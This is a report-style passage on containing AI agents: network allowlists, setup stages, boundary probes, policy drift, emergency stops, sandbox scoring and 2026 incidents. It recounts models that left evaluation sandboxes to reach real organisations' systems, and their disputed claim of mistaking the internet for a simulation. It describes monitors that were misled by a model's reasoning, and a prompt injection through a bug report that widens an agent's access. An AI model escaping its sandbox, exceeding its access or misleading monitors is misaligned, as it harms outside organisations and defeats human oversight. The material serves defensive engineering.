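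Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. Zhu and colleagues found that automatic approval let agents complete more of their legitimate work, but also let far more of the planted attacks succeed. A company that wants agents to complete more work without letting more attacks succeed needs the boundary to block the attacks that approvals would have stopped.

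NVIDIA recommends that users approve every action that would cross the sandbox's boundary, and considers it inadequate to approve an action once and let it repeat. It also warns that frequent approvals become a habit. Users can approve every crossing without falling into that habit only if crossings are rare. In the example with 1,000 tasks and 98% coverage, agents would lack access to about 400 destinations a day, and each would cause at least one approval request. NVIDIA's solution is a tiered policy. Company-wide prohibitions come first, and users can't override them. The agent can work freely in its own folder, a list permits specific operations outside it, and people decide only the remaining cases.

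When an agent works overnight on a build runner, nobody is there to answer a prompt. An unlisted request should instead fail with a clear message, and a person can review the exception the next morning. GitHub puts its warning in the pull request, which fits this workflow because a developer has to look there anyway.

### Staff, infrastructure and delay

The 14 hours a day in the earlier example cover only the handling of blocked tasks. Somebody also has to write the lists, test them on each cloud and remove old entries. Independent figures for this work are hard to find. The amount of work depends more on the number of different lists than on the number of agents, because agents that do the same kind of work can share a list.

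AWS charges for each firewall endpoint, so costs can multiply if every agent fleet has its own account. It also charges for the traffic the firewall inspects, and that cost depends largely on package downloads. If 1,000 tasks a day each download 200 megabytes, the firewall inspects 200 gigabytes a day. Most of that is probably files that could be included in a prebuilt image.

Some companies will also want software to monitor their agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Its system examines the internal activity and reasoning of very capable models, so 20% is probably an upper limit for a company that only wants to review its proxy logs.

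The sandbox and the proxy usually add little delay, but waiting for a person takes much longer. An agent blocked at six in the evening may wait until morning for someone to spend ten minutes on the problem. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, by contrast, a change to the allowlist reaches running sessions within about a minute.

### What the 2026 pauses cost OpenAI and Anthropic

The problems described so far are reasons to loosen the policy, but incidents also cause harm. Two companies that had incidents in 2026 published some details.

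After OpenAI restricted its container platform on 20 July, it used far less computing for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts, while teams changed how they worked. It then paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

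Outside experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). They had no access to OpenAI's accounts, and their estimate leaves out salaries, delayed products and any costs at the other companies affected.

OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the incident and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, so the incident doesn't account for all of it. Astra was delayed, but most of the computing power stayed in use. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class training runs fell by 59.2%, but teams assigned more to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

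After its own incidents, Anthropic paused external security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review on 31 August. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured evaluation environment run by another organisation, a route that a working default-deny policy would have blocked.

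Anthropic's figures also show how much engineering time prevention can take. In early April, before these incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Among other changes, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, the total would be 25 to 38 years of engineering time. The effort covered much more than outbound traffic, so default-deny accounts for only a small part of that total.

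Few companies have anything like a frontier training run to pause. In an incident, an ordinary company would be more likely to lose customer data, a few days of builds or the trust of a large customer. The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that an agent incident can cost millions, but they are little help in estimating a particular company's losses.

### When the control pays for itself

A control is worth its price if

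*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *C* is its yearly cost, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly probabilities of an incident without and with the control, and *L* is the average loss from an incident. *C* should include staff, infrastructure, failed tasks and extra tokens, minus the time people save on approvals. If the control also makes incidents smaller, the right-hand side becomes *p*₀*L*₀ − *p*₁*L*₁, with a separate loss for each case.

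At $100 an hour and 250 working days a year, the 14 hours a day in the earlier example cost about $350,000 a year. If an incident would cost $10 million, the policy has to lower its yearly probability by 3.5 percentage points to cover this staff time alone. With the better allowlist, the staff cost falls to about $100,000 and the required reduction falls to 1 percentage point. The wages and losses are again illustrative.

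A policy can't reduce the probability of an incident below zero. If the company has only a 2% chance of an incident each year, and an incident causes a loss of this size, the policy with the poor allowlist can't pay for itself even if it prevents every incident. The policy with the better allowlist can if it prevents at least half of them. Improving the allowlist may determine whether the policy is worth having.

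A company can measure *C* by running a sample of real tasks with and without the policy. Davidovich and colleagues have published their test software, so a company could also try a policy on the tasks they used first. The other terms are much harder to measure. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how often company agents cause serious incidents, or of how much default-deny changes that. The average loss is also uncertain because a few very large incidents may account for most of it.

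The formula is still useful in reverse. A company can calculate the reduction in probability that would justify the cost, then judge whether a reduction that large is realistic. A reduction of 1 percentage point a year seems easy to believe for the coding agent, which reads text from strangers and holds credentials for the company's source code. It is less obvious for an agent that summarises internal meeting notes, has no outside readers and never runs code.

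The same comparison applies to each entry on the allowlist. A package registry that hundreds of tasks need every day belongs on the list, at least for downloads. A public file-sharing site that one task needed last month doesn't, because an employee can fetch the file in a few minutes, and allowing the site would give every later task a way to send data out.

### Designs that cost less

Four designs reduce the harm from false denials without opening the network. A **two-stage run** probably helps the coding agent most. A setup script first downloads everything the task is likely to need. The agent then works offline, while the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox.

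In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, the setup script has full internet access, but the agent starts with none unless the user changes the setting. Secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent begins. The environment described in *Avalon-M1* also switches from a setup policy to a stricter one before the agent's first command.

If setup can fetch 18 of the 20 things a task needs, the agent depends on the allowlist for only two. If the allowlist has a 98% chance of covering each one, the agent's chance of running without being blocked rises from 67% to 96%. Setup can still fail, but it fails before the agent has used any tokens, and a script that downloads the same files each time is easier to fix than an agent whose downloads vary.

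But setup needs its own limits. Packages can run code during installation, and in Codex that code would have access to the internet and to secrets. A malicious package could send the secrets out before the offline stage begins. A company that builds its own version should restrict setup to an allowlist, give it as few secrets as possible, and require a review before the agent can edit the setup script for its next run.

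OpenAI also stores prepared environments so that later tasks start faster. Its *Cloud environments* explains that business users with access to an environment share its stored copy, so when one user resets it, they all wait for a new one. An optional maintenance script updates packages when the stored copy is out of date.

The weakness of this design is that the agent may discover halfway through that it needs another package, such as an older version of a library that might not have the bug. The agent could end its turn with a list of packages, and the harness could run a second setup stage and then resume the work. This takes a few minutes, but it is safer than opening the network because the harness receives only package names and versions, which it can check against a registry before downloading anything.

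**Allowlists for each type of task** keep the lists short without leaving out anything the task needs. A Python task doesn't need the Java registries, so removing them reduces the agent's reach without causing false denials, provided the platform classifies the task correctly. It will sometimes misclassify projects that mix languages. *Avalon-M1* gives a reason to write rules for individual tasks. In some of its training tasks, the agent could have downloaded the answer from the public Go registry, which offered later versions of the code it was supposed to fix. The agent also needed that registry for packages, so the rules had to block the paths to those versions. A company rarely minds if its agent finds an existing fix, so rules for each type of task are usually precise enough.

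**Read-only access** lets the agent visit more sites at less risk. OpenAI lets users limit Codex to the three HTTP methods that normally only read. This causes few false denials for documentation and most package downloads, although it blocks git from fetching code over HTTPS. It also leaves a way out for data, because an agent can put text into the address of the page it requests. Read-only access is therefore safer for sites that the company has chosen than for the whole web. (It also differs from the read-only mode that Zhu and colleagues tested, which stops the agent from changing files. That mode cost 34.0 points of legitimate work, which isn't surprising for coding tasks.)

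**Cached content**, such as the stored web pages OpenAI now uses in training, suits an agent that needs to read a lot and send nothing. Each missing or outdated page is a false denial, so a cache works well for documentation for established software libraries but poorly for security notices published the same day.

A company could combine these designs for the bug-fixing agent. Setup would install the project's packages from an internal snapshot, and the agent would then work with no internet access beyond the tool gateway and a documentation cache. Requests for other packages would go back to the harness. People would have to decide only the rare requests that none of these can meet, so they might still read each one.

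## Checking that containment holds across many teams

A default-deny policy is useful only while it is in force, and the people who rely on it can be wrong about whether it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how two companies wrongly believed that their test environments had no internet access. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in practice environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the environments did have it. In a few runs, models went beyond the exercise and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

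Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access and found six, across three incidents, that had ended this way. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The open connection was much easier to find than the six runs, because it existed whether or not a model used it. One attempted connection from inside an affected environment would have revealed it.

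Even the large review was incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. In September, Anthropic reported a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

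Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it also needed clear limits in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. Its cyber evaluations now run with a classifier that automatically blocks attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. In its recent evaluations, Anthropic found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of this had compromised anything outside.

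Anthropic also asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the sandbox may contact only the model's API, the API key stays outside the sandbox, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment that may be false. In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

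Monitoring alone would not have been enough. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they had mistaken the internet for a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation as too strong. It also found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A connection test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the environment.

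### Testing a boundary from inside

A boundary probe is a small program that attempts one connection or action from inside the sandbox and compares the result with the expected one. The harness runs a set of probes after it creates the sandbox and before it starts the agent, using the same user account, network and credentials that the agent will get. If any result differs from the expected one, the harness does not start the agent.

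The tests must include probes that should succeed as well as probes that should fail. If every probe were expected to fail, a sandbox whose network was down would pass every test, and the company would learn nothing about its rules. Probes that should succeed also catch some false denials before the agent has used any tokens.

An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that a block worked, because a request can arrive even if the reply gets lost. In an experiment on agent sandboxes, Red Hat (2026) placed a small web server in the same cluster namespace as the agent. The server logged every POST request it received, which showed whether stolen data had arrived. A company can run a similar listener on a server it owns outside its network and check that the log stays empty. The company should also contact the listener regularly from an ordinary machine, since a crashed listener also has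 an empty log.

For the coding agent, a short test might look like this:

| Probe from inside the sandbox | Required result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the outside listener through the proxy | Refusal, with an entry in the proxy's log | The allowlist is too wide, or the proxy is still in log-only mode |
| Contact the listener by numeric address with the proxy settings cleared, over IPv4 and IPv6 | No connection | A second route out |
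| Look up a name that isn't on the allowlist | No answer | Data can leave through DNS |
| Contact the cloud's metadata service | No connection | The agent may obtain the machine's credentials |
| Contact the old database server directly | No connection | Somebody has added a network link |
| Ask the package mirror for a file from the outside listener | Refusal, and nothing in the listener's log | The mirror can reach more than its registries |
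| Comment on a test issue that nobody assigned to the agent | Refusal by the tool gateway | The gateway's rule is too broad |
| Read the bug report, fetch the repository, install a listed package and make a short model call | All four succeed | An outage or a false denial |

The expected results have to match the platform. For example, the name-lookup probe will always give the wrong result under GKE's native rules because Google permits all lookups. The team should close that route some other way or record it as a known gap, rather than quietly delete the probe.

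If a probe that should succeed fails, the harness can retry it, since networks have brief faults. Without retries, about 4 runs in 1,000 would stop unnecessarily if each of the four probes had a 0.1% chance of failing for that reason. One retry would prevent nearly all of these stops. But if a probe that should fail succeeds even once, the run should stop.

The tests take little time. Firewalls often drop packets without replying, so a blocked connection attempt waits until it times out, but the harness can run these probes in parallel with a timeout of two or three seconds.

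The start-up check GitLab describes tests only whether the Sandbox Runtime can create a sandbox, so it would not reveal an allowlist that is too wide.

Probes at start-up also can't detect a change partway through a long run. Once the agent is working, its code could interfere with tests in the same sandbox, so the platform team needs a twin sandbox, built from the same template on the same group of machines but with no agent in it. The team can probe from the twin every hour and after each change to a policy, image, network link or cluster version. If a company with 1,000 tasks a day tested only once a quarter, a mistake would last about 45 days on average and affect about 45,000 tasks. With hourly tests, it would affect about 20.

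A fixed list covers only the routes that somebody thought of. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to let the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. AISI's test of its own platform showed that this can be cheap enough for a company to repeat after every major change. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, suggests also testing how the agent responds to a blocked task, a failing tool, and untrusted content meant to redirect it.

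### Policy drift

Policy drift is the growing gap between the limits a company believes it has set and the limits in force. It can widen even if no one changes the agent's own rules.

The most familiar cause of containment lapses is an exception that nobody removes. New network links are harder for the team running the agents to spot. A network team that connects the agents' network to that of a newly acquired company may not know that the agents are there.

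Copied templates spread old mistakes. A second team might copy the coding agent's sandbox definition, including an exception that only the first team needed. If the platform team later corrects the original, the copy still has the exception. A cloud provider or agent vendor may also change a default, so the same configuration file produces a different containment boundary after an update.

No single check catches every way containment can weaken. Comparing the live configuration with the approved files reveals manual changes, but it misses an exception that somebody approved two years ago, because the files include it. Recalculating every night what each sandbox can reach indirectly finds new links, if the calculation uses live routes rather than a diagram. An inventory that records each sandbox's template version finds outdated copies. When a provider changes a default, the company's files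 still look right, and a probe of the running sandbox may be the only check that detects the change.

Quality can slip badly when teams build quickly, as Anthropic found with its training environments. In April 2026, it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults that included misconfiguration, broken tasks and scoring that models could cheat. Many of the faults had nothing to do with the network, so the figure doesn't measure network drift. But the causes would be familiar in any large company, because teams were producing environments faster than Anthropic's systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false positives.

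### Rules that projects can't weaken

Many platform teams keep policies as code, which means they write the rules in versioned files that software applies to the network. Each change then has an author, a reviewer and a date. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes one version, in which a project's network rules are in a configuration file in its repository. Branch protection and merge approval control who can change the file. GitLab warns that a change to the file affects every user who later starts a flow in the project.

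The coding agent works in the same repository. A malicious bug report could lead it to propose wider network access for itself within a long and otherwise sensible change. The company should require approval for that file from whoever owns the boundary, or keep the file in a repository the agent can't write to.

A central team can't review every file in hundreds of projects, but it can set minimum rules that projects may tighten but not loosen, as METR's Hawk does for evaluations. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes such rules for agents' tools. The owner of a top-level group sets each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and a project's rule must be at least as strict. If the service that works out the rules has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. But a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", so the owner has to set a minimum for the control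 to have any effect.

Network allowlists need more flexibility because projects have good reasons to add destinations. The central team could forbid some outright, such as the metadata service and the payroll network, and require its approval for any site where strangers can publish or receive data. Projects could add the rest themselves. The minimum should also require every sandbox to fail closed, pass its probes and send its logs to a store that the project can't edit.

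A minimum containment standard is easier to enforce on one platform than on twenty. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to centralised infrastructure with robust isolation. A company with agents on laptops and three clouds may not be able to do the same, but it can at least reduce the number of sandbox templates it supports.

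Each boundary also needs a named owner and a deputy who approve exceptions, receive the alert when a probe gives the wrong result, and have the authority to stop the agents. If the alert goes to a shared mailbox instead, the company will still be protected overnight because the agents won't start, but nobody may find out why until developers complain in the morning.

### An emergency stop across clouds

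Anthropic's classifier ends a single run. A company also needs a way to stop all its agents on every cloud at once, and the order of the steps matters:

1. The tool gateway and the model gateway refuse all requests from agents.
2. The scheduler on each cloud stops starting new runs.
3. Firewalls on each cloud drop all traffic from the agents' subnets, including open connections.
4. The identity team revokes the agents' credentials.
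5. The platform team saves the logs and disks, and only then deletes the sandboxes.

The gateways come first because one switch there can cover every cloud. An agent cut off from the model can't decide what to do next, but commands already running continue, so the company still needs the other steps. The firewalls have to close open connections explicitly, since these can outlast a policy change. If the agents have their own subnets, the billing system keeps running throughout.

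Each cloud needs an account, set up in advance, that can make only these changes. The response team should be able to use it even when the company's normal sign-in service is down, and no agent should have access to it.

Somebody also has to decide to use the stop. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. He was discussing attackers' agents, but a company's own agents work just as fast. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* proposes borrowing the US nuclear industry's approach, in which automatic controls act first, then an officer on site, and an outside regulator mainly audits both.

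A company could decide in advance that if a forbidden connection from a twin sandbox succeeds, the affected fleet stops automatically and only its owner can restart it. Stopping every fleet would disrupt more work, so a person should trigger it, without having to call a meeting first. Regular drills would show how long each cloud takes to cut off its last sandbox. Karliner would require proof that shutdown and credential revocation work before any agent is deployed.

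### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

A company with several kinds of sandbox needs a way to compare them. The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed one in March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and gives each a strength score:

- **0**: no control.
- **1**: a control that the program can ignore, such as a proxy address in an environment variable.
- **2**: software enforces the limit and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
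- **3**: the kernel enforces the limit and nobody can undo it during the run.
- **4**: the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely each control can distinguish between requests. The project also provides *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, instructions an AI model can follow to score a product.

The table below applies the strength scale to an Inspect run with its default Docker configuration and to a GitLab flow on a company's build runner. InfoQ (2026) presents GitLab's approach as an example of where the industry is going, so it is a fair stand-in for a typical company set-up. The scores are estimates from documentation and don't come from georgebuilds.

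| Layer | Inspect, default configuration | GitLab flow with its sandbox running |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 3: container | 3: process sandbox |
| Resource limits | 0, unless the researcher sets some | 0, unless the runner sets some |
| Files | 3: only the container's own files | 3: the flow can write only to the project and temporary folders |
| Network | 4: no network access | 3: list of permitted domains |
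| Credentials | 4: the model key stays outside | 1: the setup script can read access tokens |
| Control of actions | 0: any command | 2 if an owner sets tool rules, otherwise 0 |
| Logs | 2: Inspect records commands from outside | 2: the runner keeps a job log |

GitLab's network score of 3 follows the one georgebuilds gives Claude Code, which uses the same kind of sandbox. A stricter scorer might give it a 2 because a proxy filters the traffic by domain.

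Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. The Inspect run passes, but the GitLab flow fails because of its tokens. For the same reason, georgebuilds says the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

The scores don't measure how much damage an agent could do. Inspect scores 0 for control of actions, which matters little because its sandbox contains nothing that anybody needs, but a company with the same score could lose a repository. A network score also doesn't show what an agent can reach through the permitted services, so a short allowlist can score very well even if it includes an unrestricted mirror.

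To score a combination of products, georgebuilds takes the highest score at each layer. The result can be too high. If one product filters only web traffic and another covers all traffic less strictly, the higher score applies only to web traffic.

The chief executive of Coder wrote the TechRadar article about the taxonomy. Coder sells development environments to companies, so he has an interest in how buyers judge them, but his criticisms are sound. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its score for logs doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. He also notes that nearly all of the project's scores, which cover 26 products, are based on documentation instead of hands-on tests. Scoring Irregular's environments from their description would have given the network a 4, when the true score was 0. The project includes a probe for checking such claims,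 and a company should run it before trusting any score, including those in the table above.

### What official bodies ask for

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general; a recent executive order tells agencies to use the term (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

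The ten practices are voluntary and cover incidents from preparation to public reporting. Several match the measures above. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use infrastructure, strict allowlists behind a monitored gateway, ways to stop agents quickly, drills and independent auditors. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also want organisations to check that their monitors work, and to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume after an incident. Leadership has to be satisfied with a risk assessment before work starts or resumes, and a passed set of probes would give leaders better evidence than a colleague's assurance.

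The guidance fits a lab better than a company. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Its central term, a "control incident", covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If an attacker used a malicious bug report to make the coding agent leak source code, that would be an ordinary security incident, not a control incident. Many companies are more likely to face this kind of attack, so they will need their existing incident plan as well. Parnes, an executive at Mitiga, which sells incident response, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance leaves the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed.

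CISA and other national agencies have also issued advice about attackers who use agents, much of it familiar, such as segmenting networks and centralising logs. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys as well, because these attackers' tools currently work quickly rather than stealthily and are likely to interact with decoys. A company could use the same method to monitor its own agents by placing a fake credential or server in their network segment. No task needs the decoy, so any use of it should trigger an immediate alert.

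### Who answers for a shared boundary

After the July disclosures, Irregular and Anthropic both accepted some of the blame. In CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it unintentionally made internet access available. It plans to document its set-ups better, monitor logs more closely and share information faster. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This attitude is useful for customers too, because a fault between two organisations lasts longer when each expects the other to check for it.

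Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on these disclosures, cautions that two in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but considers the risk no longer hypothetical. A company that deploys agents usually has at least two outside parties in its boundary:

| Party | What it controls | What the company needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Physical machines, virtual machine software and the system that applies network rules | Notice before a default changes, and traffic logs |
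| Agent vendor | The agent program, often its sandbox, and the preset allowlist | A list of connections that bypass the allowlist, records of tool calls, and a contact who can stop the agent at night |
| The company | Settings, credentials, exceptions and internal services | Its own probe results and a named owner |

In practice, the company has to take responsibility for the whole boundary, because only the company knows all three parts and it decided to give the agent access. Legal liability is separate and depends on contracts and local law. Authorities may well start with the company whose agent did the damage. For example, Karliner notes that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed it after the Hugging Face incident.

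Contracts and set-up documents should describe the boundary in testable terms. One party may take "isolated environment" to mean no internet access, while the other takes it to mean no access to production systems. A list of connections that must fail leaves less room for misunderstanding, especially if it records who last tested them and when.

The company can test a hosted agent this way too. It can't install a firewall on the vendor's machines, but an agent session that runs commands can run most of the probes in the table. The vendor would still hold many of the logs, and the company might not detect an incident itself. None of the organisations affected in July that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had detected the activity. A company should therefore agree in advance how quickly its vendor will report an incident and hand over the records.
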